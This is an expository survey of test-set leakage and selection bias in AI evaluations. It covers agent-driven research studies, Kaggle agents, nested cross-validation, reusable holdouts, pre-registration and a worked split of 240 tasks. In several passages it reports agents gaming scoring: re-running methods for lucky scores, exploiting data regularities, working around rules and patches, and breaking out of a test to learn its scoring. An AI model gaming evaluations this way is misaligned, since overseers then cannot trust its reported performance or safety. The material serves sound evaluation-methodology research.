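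One way around the problem is for a developer to set a relative threshold, promising extra precautions for any model that outscores a reference model with a known safety record. If both models take the same test, the effect of its difficulty on their scores partly cancels out. But the comparison is fair only if the developer has tuned both models equally on that test, and the newer model will usually have had more tuning. The reference also has to stay fixed. If each new model becomes the reference for the next, and the developer dismisses small increases as noise, capability could rise substantially over ten releases without triggering the precautions.

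## AI agents that search against a held-out score

Developers tuned image classifiers on the ImageNet test set for almost a decade, whereas a team of AI agents can make hundreds of scored attempts at one problem in a few days. The agents read each score before deciding what to try next, so the whole search is adaptive. If they share their results, each agent also learns from the others' scores. In one recent project, an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, so there is little reason to stop early. Agents make selection easier to study in one respect, because they log every attempt and researchers can count how many the best one was chosen from.

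### Nine agents and one test set

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Claude agents at Anthropic had outperformed people at weak-to-strong supervision. The measure was again performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own broad research direction and isolated workspace, but they shared findings and code. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

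The agents sent predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR but never the correct labels. This kept the correct labels out of the training data, but they still influenced the choice of method through the score. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains a CCS probe and picks the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. It also averages over 16 random seeds instead of keeping the best one. Neither the sign choice nor the averaging needs correct labels. But the agents found this method by following the PGR, which a team without correct labels would not have had.

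The agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set", although part of the test set came from different datasets than the training data. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation, so information about the test set could build up over generations. Agents also exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answers, and found unintended ways to learn some of the answers. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the task.

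Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the test in the same ways. Part of the reason may be that a single exact score can carry a lot of information. Under Russo and Zou's bound, ten exact accuracy scores on a 2,000-item test can carry enough information for a bias of up to 14 percentage points. This is the worst case, but it shows why a cap of a hundred submissions would offer no real guarantee. In August 2026, METR found that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

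### What carried over to other data

Luck in picking the best method probably explains only a small part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. If the test had 2,000 items and the supervisor and ceiling were ten points apart, a score would have a standard error of about 0.1 on the PGR scale. The best of 100 equally good methods would then score 0.24 too high if their errors were independent, or 0.11 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Errors of that size make the ranking of the agents' best methods uncertain, but they are much smaller than the reported gain. Adaptive search and gaming could have inflated the scores further, so results on other data are better evidence.

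Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming datasets, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while most of the hand-tuned methods reached about 0.2. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model could do much less on code.

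A method that had only fitted the chat test would have been very unlikely to reach 0.94 on mathematics, so much of the improvement must be real. However, the transfer test was not fully held out, because the rules allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new datasets, although they prohibited changes to the method. If that tuning used the test scores, both results include some selection noise and a tuning advantage.

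Agents could solve the mathematics and code datasets through shortcuts that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's abilities, so the researchers reserved these datasets for testing transfer. The shortcuts also worked on test problems meant to differ from the training data, such as harder programming tasks. These harder tasks came from the same collection and had the same regularities, so holding them out did not expose the shortcuts.

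The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal from the base model was too weak, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, so this did not directly test the method that scored 0.97. Still, the result suggests that a large gain on two small models may depend on features of those models.

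### Separate data for searching, choosing and testing

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used different benchmarks for different purposes. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small open model. The agents never saw a test question because they submitted the trained model instead of a list of predictions.

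| Data | Do the agents see the scores? | What the scores decide | Example for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks to optimise | Yes | What to try next, and the order of the leaderboard | HarmBench and two sets from JailbreakBench |
| Capability benchmarks | Pass or fail | Whether a method is disqualified | General knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following |
| One held-out benchmark | No | Which leading method goes on to the audits | StrongREJECT |
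| Open-ended audits | No | Nothing | Conversations that an auditing model invents |

With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' target combined the $B$ benchmarks they were optimising as follows:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad G=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B}c_b\Big)^{1/B}$$

Here $c_b$ is the share of the possible improvement on benchmark $b$ that a method achieves, which the researchers call the headroom closed. If a method closes half the headroom on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, $G$ is 0.23, whereas the ordinary average is 0.35. If any benchmark does not improve, $G$ is zero. An agent therefore gains little by fitting one benchmark closely. When the researchers gave agents a single benchmark to optimise, the resulting method did not generalise.

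The agents' processes had no permission to read the held-out data, which belonged to a separate user account. The researchers then audited whichever of the leading leaderboard methods had the best held-out score, so they call the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice and the audits the test. They also reported the held-out score of whichever method led the leaderboard, and it beat the untrained model's for all ten behaviours. The held-out benchmark was a proper test in that comparison because no choice had depended on the held-out scores.

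The audits used Petri, a tool in which one model makes up a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are much better evidence than a leaderboard score, although some held-out benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones than others. The held-out benchmark for power seeking consisted of unseen games from a collection that the agents were already optimising on, while the one for prompt injection was a new kind of task that required using tools.

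Methods that scored well on the optimised benchmarks did not always do well in audits. In a side experiment, agents could use only methods that a judge considered novel. Their methods scored at least as well on those benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the result upward, and they do not treat the agents' and humans' scores as directly comparable.

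A rough calculation gives the size of that bias. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items each. Suppose there are four of them, the untrained model scores 60% on each, and 150 methods all truly reach 70%, closing a quarter of the headroom. The best method will appear to close about 11 percentage points more of the headroom than it really does if the methods' errors are independent, and about 5 points more if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A bias of this size would matter, since the full system closed 23% and 29% of the headroom in two comparisons on sycophancy. The best human idea benefited less from luck because it had only about three competitors on average.

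Selecting the best-scoring method can also hide damage to a model's capabilities. The capability check rejected a method only if its confidence interval on some capability benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. The reported method made instruction-following worse for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Among 150 methods, some that do slightly more damage than the check should allow will pass by luck, so the selected method's true losses may be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

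In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to raise the audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and kept the one with the best audit score. That solution reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65% is a validation score. Sonnet 5 had used the audits to guide its search, so they were no longer an independent test of the result.

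### Re-running a method for a lucky score

After each run, a second model read the agents' work to look for cheating, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had re-run the same method in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In most of the other cases, the agent tried to get around the rules on training data or the review of proposals. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and no flagged method became a reported result.

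An agent can raise its score by re-running a method even when the test data is secret, because it needs only the score. If it runs the same method five times and keeps the best result, the score rises on average by 1.16 times the standard deviation between runs. This improves the agent's position on the leaderboard, which ranks by best score. An agent that tries 150 different methods in good faith benefits from luck in the same way, and a monitor that looks for cheating has no reason to flag it.

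The low rate of cheating may not hold for other agents. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher more intent on reward could overfit held-out data or pick favourable runs.

### Machine-learning competitions

Experiments with agents that build machine-learning models can directly measure how much choosing by test score improves results. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied this on 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. In each attempt, an agent has up to 24 hours to write a program that trains a model, check the model's validation score, and keep revising the program. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. The best agent reached 47.7%.

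In a typical run of an earlier agent, the validation score kept rising while the test score levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much this lowered performance, the researchers let agents search by validation score as usual but chose the final program by its test score. This oracle selection raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using the test score throughout the search raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent. Oracle selection alone produced all of this gain for two of the four agents and more than 60% of it for the other two, which always built on the program with the best score so far.

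A team that let its agent choose this way and reported the result as an ordinary score would have overstated a medal rate in the forties by roughly a quarter. Some of that gain comes from luck on the test items, and some from picking programs that are truly better. Toledo and colleagues recovered about 10 points by submitting the three programs with the best validation scores. That result counts only the best of the three test scores, so it also involves a little oracle selection.

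Many of the same researchers later disputed that overfitting had caused the decline. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, point out that the earlier agents had measured their own validation scores, often on a different random split for each program. Programming errors could also produce a perfect validation score and mislead the rest of the search. Their new system used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring programs during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. The split was the same for every program, and the agents saw no labels from the two 10% parts.

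With this change, performance kept improving over 72 hours. The paper's text reports that the change added 13 percentile points at 24 hours and 18 at 72, but its results table implies 15 and 20. Choosing the final program by its score on the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. Both methods were only about 4 points worse than choosing by test score.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline, not memorization of the data. In practice the two have much the same effect, since a program that wins because of an easy split has benefited from selection noise. Using one fixed split helps because it makes the programs' errors more correlated. The researchers add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

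Developers have reported that some agents on the public leaderboard of *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used leaked test labels. In mid-February 2026, the two highest entries, at 77.8% and 62.7%, were marked as having known leakage. The best unmarked entries scored 61.3%. The mark depends on developers reporting the leak themselves, so unmarked entries may also have used test labels.

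### Why large validation sets held up

In ordinary use, agents may overfit much less than the worst-case theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested Claude agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Instead of a score, some agents received a single bit after each attempt, indicating whether it beat the best so far. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. The bit also makes it possible to calculate a guarantee. If an agent makes at most $T$ attempts, the error in the measured accuracy of its $j$-th improvement is, with high probability, at most

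$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation items and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of failure. $N_j$ counts the possible histories of successes and failures. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other $j-1$ can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ attempts. With 50 attempts and 5,000 items, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 items, about the average in Anthropic's August study, the limits would be 12 and 23.5 points, which is too loose to certify most improvements.

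Bertran and colleagues think agents usually overfit little because good strategies are short. They had a model compress an agent's strategy into 32 tokens and gave this note to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent largely matched the original agent's performance. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 improvements looked more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. This advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from the note. So the instructions and access an agent gets may matter as much as the number of attempts, at least when the validation set is large.

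### Choosing what to report after seeing the test scores

Some systems carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished paper, and decide which experiment to write up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that could not have been in any model's training data. The component that ranks experiments could see their test scores, although neither system trained on the test data.

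To measure the effect, the researchers collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores only, so that the experiment with the worst validation score had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. Each percentage in the table comes from 200 trials.

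| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 was thus more likely to choose the experiment with the worst validation score than the one with the best. The invented task had 10,000 test items, so picking the highest-scoring of five equally good experiments would have inflated the score by only about half a point. On a safety test with 140 items, the same selection would add around 5 points. Both systems ran on models that are now old, but the fault lay partly in their design, which showed test scores to the component that made the choice.

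A reader of the finished paper can rarely tell that this has happened. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of fault, including this one, in projects by the two systems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. For selection after the fact, the logs and code raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 70%, but it still missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects.

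## Protocols that keep tuning data out of the result

Most protocols for handling tuning data correct only for selection noise. The tuning advantage remains on fresh test data, so addressing it usually requires fuller reporting or another experiment.

### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used simulated gene data to measure the bias from trying many settings and reporting the lowest cross-validated error. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each class, with random values for 6,000 genes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

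They tuned a shrunken centroids classifier, which has one setting that controls how many genes it uses. With the best setting for each dataset, the cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. For a support vector machine, another standard classifier, with two tuned settings, it averaged 41.7%. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low. Unlike the cancer studies that Ambroise and McLachlan corrected, the support vector machine test selected its genes again in every round, so the bias came only from tuning the settings.

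Nested cross-validation treats tuning as part of training and repeats it every time:

1. Set one of the 40 samples aside.
2. Divide the other 39 into ten parts. For each candidate setting, train on nine parts, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test once.
3. Take the setting with the lowest average error and train a classifier with it on all 39 samples.
4. Test that classifier on the sample set aside at the start.
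5. Repeat all of this for each of the 40 samples and average the results.

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole procedure, tuning included, and $D$ the dataset, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{i\});\,i\big)$$

The team gets the classifier it will use by running steps 2 and 3 once on all 40 samples. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure under another name.

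On the random data, the nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain part of a similar gap in data with a real signal, where the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. But an extra sample can't help when the data are random. A likelier reason for the gap in that case is that removing a sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other. With no signal to learn from, a classifier tends to predict the larger class, which is always wrong for the removed sample.

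The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 20 candidate settings, the procedure trains 8,040 classifiers, compared with 201 for ordinary tuning. This is practical for probes that read stored activations, but hardly for agents that take hours per task. Boulesteix and Strobl accept nested cross-validation as a remedy when tuning one method, but do not yet recommend it as a standard way to choose between whole methods. In that case, besides the extra computation, the final figure would average over different methods, so it is hard to say what it describes.

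Nested cross-validation also fails if someone makes a choice outside the loop, for instance by writing the prompt after reading all the examples. It cannot make up for a lack of data either. A team with 16 labelled requests could use it, but at 60% accuracy the estimate would have a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points.

### Scoring that gives less away

A leaderboard cannot use nested cross-validation, because competitors usually submit answers and keep the method that produced them. It can, however, limit what competitors learn from each score. In the Ladder, the leaderboard by Blum and Hardt, the display changes only if a new attempt is clearly better than the best so far. Write $\hat L(a_t)$ for the measured error of attempt $t$, $R_{t-1}$ for the error on display, and $\eta$ for a step size that the organiser fixes in advance. Then

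$$R_t=\begin{cases}\hat L(a_t)\ \text{rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if }\hat L(a_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This blocks the boosting attack, because the competitor can no longer see which random answer sheets did slightly better than chance. Each time a random sheet changes the display, another change becomes less likely, so only a few random sheets change it.

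Blum and Hardt proved that after $t$ attempts on $n$ items, however the competitor chose them,

$$\Pr\Big[\big|\min_{i\le t}L(a_i)-R_t\big|>\varepsilon+\eta\Big]\le\exp\Big(-2\varepsilon^2n+\big(\tfrac1\eta+2\big)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta}+1\Big)$$

where $L$ is the true error. For 20 attempts and 95% confidence, the best choice of $\eta$ guarantees an error of at most 8 points with 50,000 items, 19 points with 4,000 and 50 points with 240. The last of these is worthless. The proof has to cover every sequence of displays that could have occurred. A small step size allows a great many sequences, while a large one makes the displayed score coarse. The best compromise between the two improves only with the cube root of the number of items, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

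The Ladder does better in practice than this worst case. In a simulated boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, its bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of a fixed list. The version tested has no preset step size and instead requires a new attempt to beat the old one by one standard error of the difference. If two scaffolds disagree on 15% of 240 tasks, the new one must lead by more than six tasks, so smaller improvements don't count even when they are real.

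Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the scores in a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does honest competitors little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder would prevent overfitting.

The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A group of AI agents that submit separately and share their findings is much like a competitor with many accounts.

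Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout for analysts who need to check many things besides a final score. The analyst works freely on the training data but can query the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a quantity, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program computes it on both datasets and compares the difference with a threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
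3. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out value with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

One test of Thresholdout used data with 10,000 random features and random labels. An analyst looked for features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. When the analyst used the held-out data directly, the classifier seemed to be over 63% accurate on its 10,000 examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of four points, the analyst got a valid estimate of the accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried a signal, the analyst still found a good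 classifier using Thresholdout.

The number of held-out items needed for an accuracy of $\tau$ over $m$ questions, with failure probability $\beta$ and a budget of $B$, grows roughly like

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\sqrt{B}$$

Extra questions therefore add little to the number of test items required, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the theorem's constants are very large. For 20 questions, at most one of which reveals overfitting, it requires about 1.1 million items to keep answers within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires. Small test sets are still a problem for the method, because the noise has to hide the influence of any single item, which is larger in a smaller set. One item moves a score by 0.01 points in a set of 10,000 and by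 0.4 points in a set of 240.

A second program from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of yeses. An evaluator might ask whether a candidate scores at least ten points worse on the held-out tasks than on the development tasks. With 20 questions and at most two yeses, only 211 series of answers are possible. On 240 items, the final candidate's score then has at most a 5% chance of being more than 13 points too high. That margin is still wide, but it is far more useful than 50 points.

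### Committing to a plan

Evaluators can also reduce the number of choices they make after seeing results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for this. Evaluators define their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and write a project plan. Before collecting the data, they pre-register all of this by uploading it to a repository that records the time. They then collect the data, starting with pilot runs, analyse them, and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

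To limit leakage through the evaluators' choices, the plan should state how they will divide the tasks, how many set-ups they may try and which score they will use to choose between them. It should also define what counts as a bug in a task. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose to fix only the tasks that a favoured model failed.

Carro and colleagues allow changes to the plan as long as the evaluators explain them. They expect the extra paperwork to be worth the effort, partly because it exposes bad designs before anyone spends money on running them. They also warn that the protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work or very short deadlines, and the latter is a problem for safety teams that have a few days to test a new model. One workaround is to register a standard plan once and reuse it for each model.

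Pre-registration does not reduce selection noise by itself. A team could register a plan to try 500 prompts and report the best, follow it, and still publish an inflated score, although readers would at least know about the 500 prompts. A team could also run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public feedback on the plan would discourage this, especially if reviewers can demand changes. The plan also cannot undo earlier leakage, for instance if the registered probe layer comes from a study that used the same test data. There is little evidence yet on how much the protocol helps with AI evaluations. Five of its six demonstrations apply it to studies that other people had already designed, and the sixth is hypothetical.

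A stronger commitment is to let someone else hold the test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started such a programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in July 2026. Developers can volunteer models for testing on data they have never seen, in an environment closed to outsiders. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none tests for deception or dangerous capabilities. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

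A closed environment mainly prevents contamination. It also prevents leakage through choices if each developer gets only one score, but every further score helps the developer tune to the test. The third party therefore has to limit attempts as well as guard the data.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Kapoor and colleagues discovered test tasks inside an agent's prompt only by searching the logs, and Liu found a scaffold whose attempts often did not reach the grader. If the developer cannot read the logs, the third party has to look for such faults, ideally in successful runs as well as failed ones.

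### Reporting the search

Readers can estimate how much of a best score is due to luck only if they know how many options the team tried, and teams rarely report this number. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 92% described how they divided their data and 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the range searched.

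A useful report would start with the data budget, including any labels known to have informed earlier teams' choices. It would then give the number of options tried, including abandoned ones, and the average score as well as the best. A team making a low-data claim should also say which choices it could have made with only the labels it claims to have used.

Dodge and colleagues recommend going further and reporting the expected best score for every number of trials. Suppose a team has tried some randomly chosen settings. Let $F(v)$ be the share of them that scored $v$ or less, and $F^-(v)$ the share that scored less than $v$. The expected best of $n$ trials is then approximately

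$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_n=\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n-F^-(v)^n\big]$$

If four random settings scored 50, 55, 60 and 65%, the expected best score is 57.5% after one trial, 60.6% after two and 63.1% after four. The team has already run all four, so the curve requires no new experiments.

Such curves can show that the better model depends on the number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the network did with more. They also estimated how many trials it would take to match one paper's published results on a set of science questions. The simplest baseline needed two and the paper's new method needed 20, which suggests that its developers had tuned the new method more.

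The formula's estimate is slightly too low because it allows the same setting to come up twice, which is why it gives 63.1% for four trials when the best of the four scored 65%. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and derived an unbiased estimator. Dodge and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that two biased estimators led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one about which of two models was better, apparently because they were less noisy. Either version is good enough for spotting a badly under-tuned baseline.

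A more serious limitation is that the curve shows validation scores, so it still contains selection noise. It also assumes independent random trials, so it does not describe tuning by a person or an AI agent who reads each score before choosing the next setting. Finally, the range of settings reflects past experience that the trial count leaves out. For a familiar method, people who count only ten new trials already know roughly where the good values lie.

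A team can avoid choosing between prompts by writing ten in advance and reporting their average score. The team then can't pick a prompt that scored well by luck, and it needs no labels for choosing one. However, testing takes ten times as many model runs, and the average understates what a user could achieve by tuning the prompt. Combining the answers from all ten prompts, as hyperparameter ensembles combine predictions from models trained with different settings, may close some of that gap. With either method, the prompts must not be variations on one that did well on the same test.

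### A leakage audit

If the team has kept all its candidates, an auditor can measure how much the choice among them might have affected a result. The auditor scores each candidate on the test data, then compares three ways of choosing.

| Selection | How the auditor chooses | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Averages the test scores of all candidates | Performance with no labels for choosing |
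| Honest | Picks a candidate using only the labels in the claim, then looks up its test score | Performance that the claim can support |
| Oracle | Takes the highest test score | The most that choosing could have produced |

Perez and colleagues' ADAPET experiment was in effect such an audit. Honest selection did no better than random selection, and oracle selection beat both by three to four points.

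The auditor can separate luck from real improvement in the gap between honest and oracle selection by choosing on one half of the test data and scoring on the other, as in the experiment with MMLU-Pro prompts. The gap that remains is mostly tuning advantage.

A published score close to the oracle score is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone used the test data, because an honest choice sometimes happens to be the best one. The audit can also miss leakage. If the team wrote all its prompts after studying the test items, even the random score is too high. The random score is also too high if the team deleted some candidates, since those are usually the worst ones. The audit requires a full test run for every candidate, after which the test set is no longer sealed, so the team should record its official score first.

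### Official guidance

The clearest official advice on tuning data comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July 2026, it recommended that evaluators divide test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only. Evaluators should not look at the last set while tuning, and they should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they kept the final one. The Network's glossary describes pre-registration as best practice.

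These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the absolute number of items matters more. With 240 items, they would leave 48 to 72 for the final score. At 60% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, which is rather large for a decision about a dangerous capability. An evaluator choosing among only a few set-ups can usually tune on fewer items and seal more.

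The Network's document covers automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to misbehave, although the Network says many of the document's practices also apply to agents. For much of safety testing, the Network therefore gives no equivalent official advice on how to divide the data.

The Network built on NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the draft's practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. NIST also asked the public which practices were already established and which were still emerging.

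The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places firmer demands on the developers that sign it. According to the Network, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluators set out to measure rather than a fault in the experiment. A developer that tuned a safeguard on the reported test cases would struggle to show internal validity. Carro and colleagues add that signatories must conduct state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk, a standard that should become stricter as methods improve.

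### Dividing 240 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 240 tasks that test whether an agent can break into computer systems, and splits them into 60 for development, 60 for validation and 120 for a sealed test set. This differs from METR's guidelines, which provide only for development and test suites, and from Anthropic's August 2026 study, which used different benchmarks for searching, choosing and auditing.

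The evaluator reads failed runs on the development tasks, fixes bugs and builds 20 set-ups, each with its own prompt and scaffold. The evaluator then runs all 20 on the validation tasks, runs the best one once on the sealed tasks, and publishes the following figures.

| Entry in the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Data budget | 120 tasks (60 development, 60 validation) |
| Set-ups compared | 20 |
| Average validation score | 56% |
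| Winner's validation score | 63% (38 of 60) |
| Winner's sealed score | 60% (72 of 120) |
| 95% confidence interval for the sealed score | 51 to 69% |

The winning set-up scored three points lower on the sealed test than on validation. Choosing the winner by noisy validation scores would produce a drop of about this size if the set-ups' true success rates had a standard deviation of 3 points and their errors had a correlation of 0.8. A single drop of this size could also be chance.

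The split makes the sealed score less precise. At 60% accuracy, its standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 if all 240 tasks had counted. The split also makes the choice of set-up slightly worse. Under the same assumptions, Hu and Tang's formula implies that the best of 20 set-ups on 60 validation tasks is truly 4.1 points better than the average set-up. Choosing on all 240 tasks would raise this to 5.1 points, so an evaluator who uses the split misses about one point of the model's ability.

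In return, the evaluator avoids the bias that comes from choosing a set-up and scoring it on the same tasks. If 20 set-ups are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores on all 240 tasks is about 6 points too high on average. The typical error from bias and random variation together is then 6.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the sealed score.

When the set-ups are closely related, the score on all 240 tasks can be more accurate than the sealed score. If the set-ups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 240-task score is still too high on average, but this bias shrinks to 2.6 points and the typical total error to 3.9, slightly better than the sealed score. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.64. This calculation assumes a fixed list of equally good set-ups, so it does not cover an evaluator or agent who keeps revising the scaffold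 after each score.

The evaluator should also keep related tasks together when dividing them. If the 240 tasks consist of 40 simulated networks with six tasks each, a scaffold tuned on one task may contain information about the other five. Assigning each network to a single set prevents this, but it makes the uncertainty in the score more obvious. If results within a network have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the sealed score is about 7 points instead of 4.5. The evaluator can reduce this error by building more networks. Adding tasks to the existing ones would help much less.

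The sealed tasks are fully useful only once. If the evaluator improves the scaffold after seeing the 60% score and then tests the next model on the same 120 tasks, those tasks are now validation tasks. Splitting them into two sealed sets of 60 would allow a fresh test for each of two models, but would raise the standard error of each score to 6.3 points. An organisation that tests a new model every few months therefore has to keep paying experts to write new tasks.
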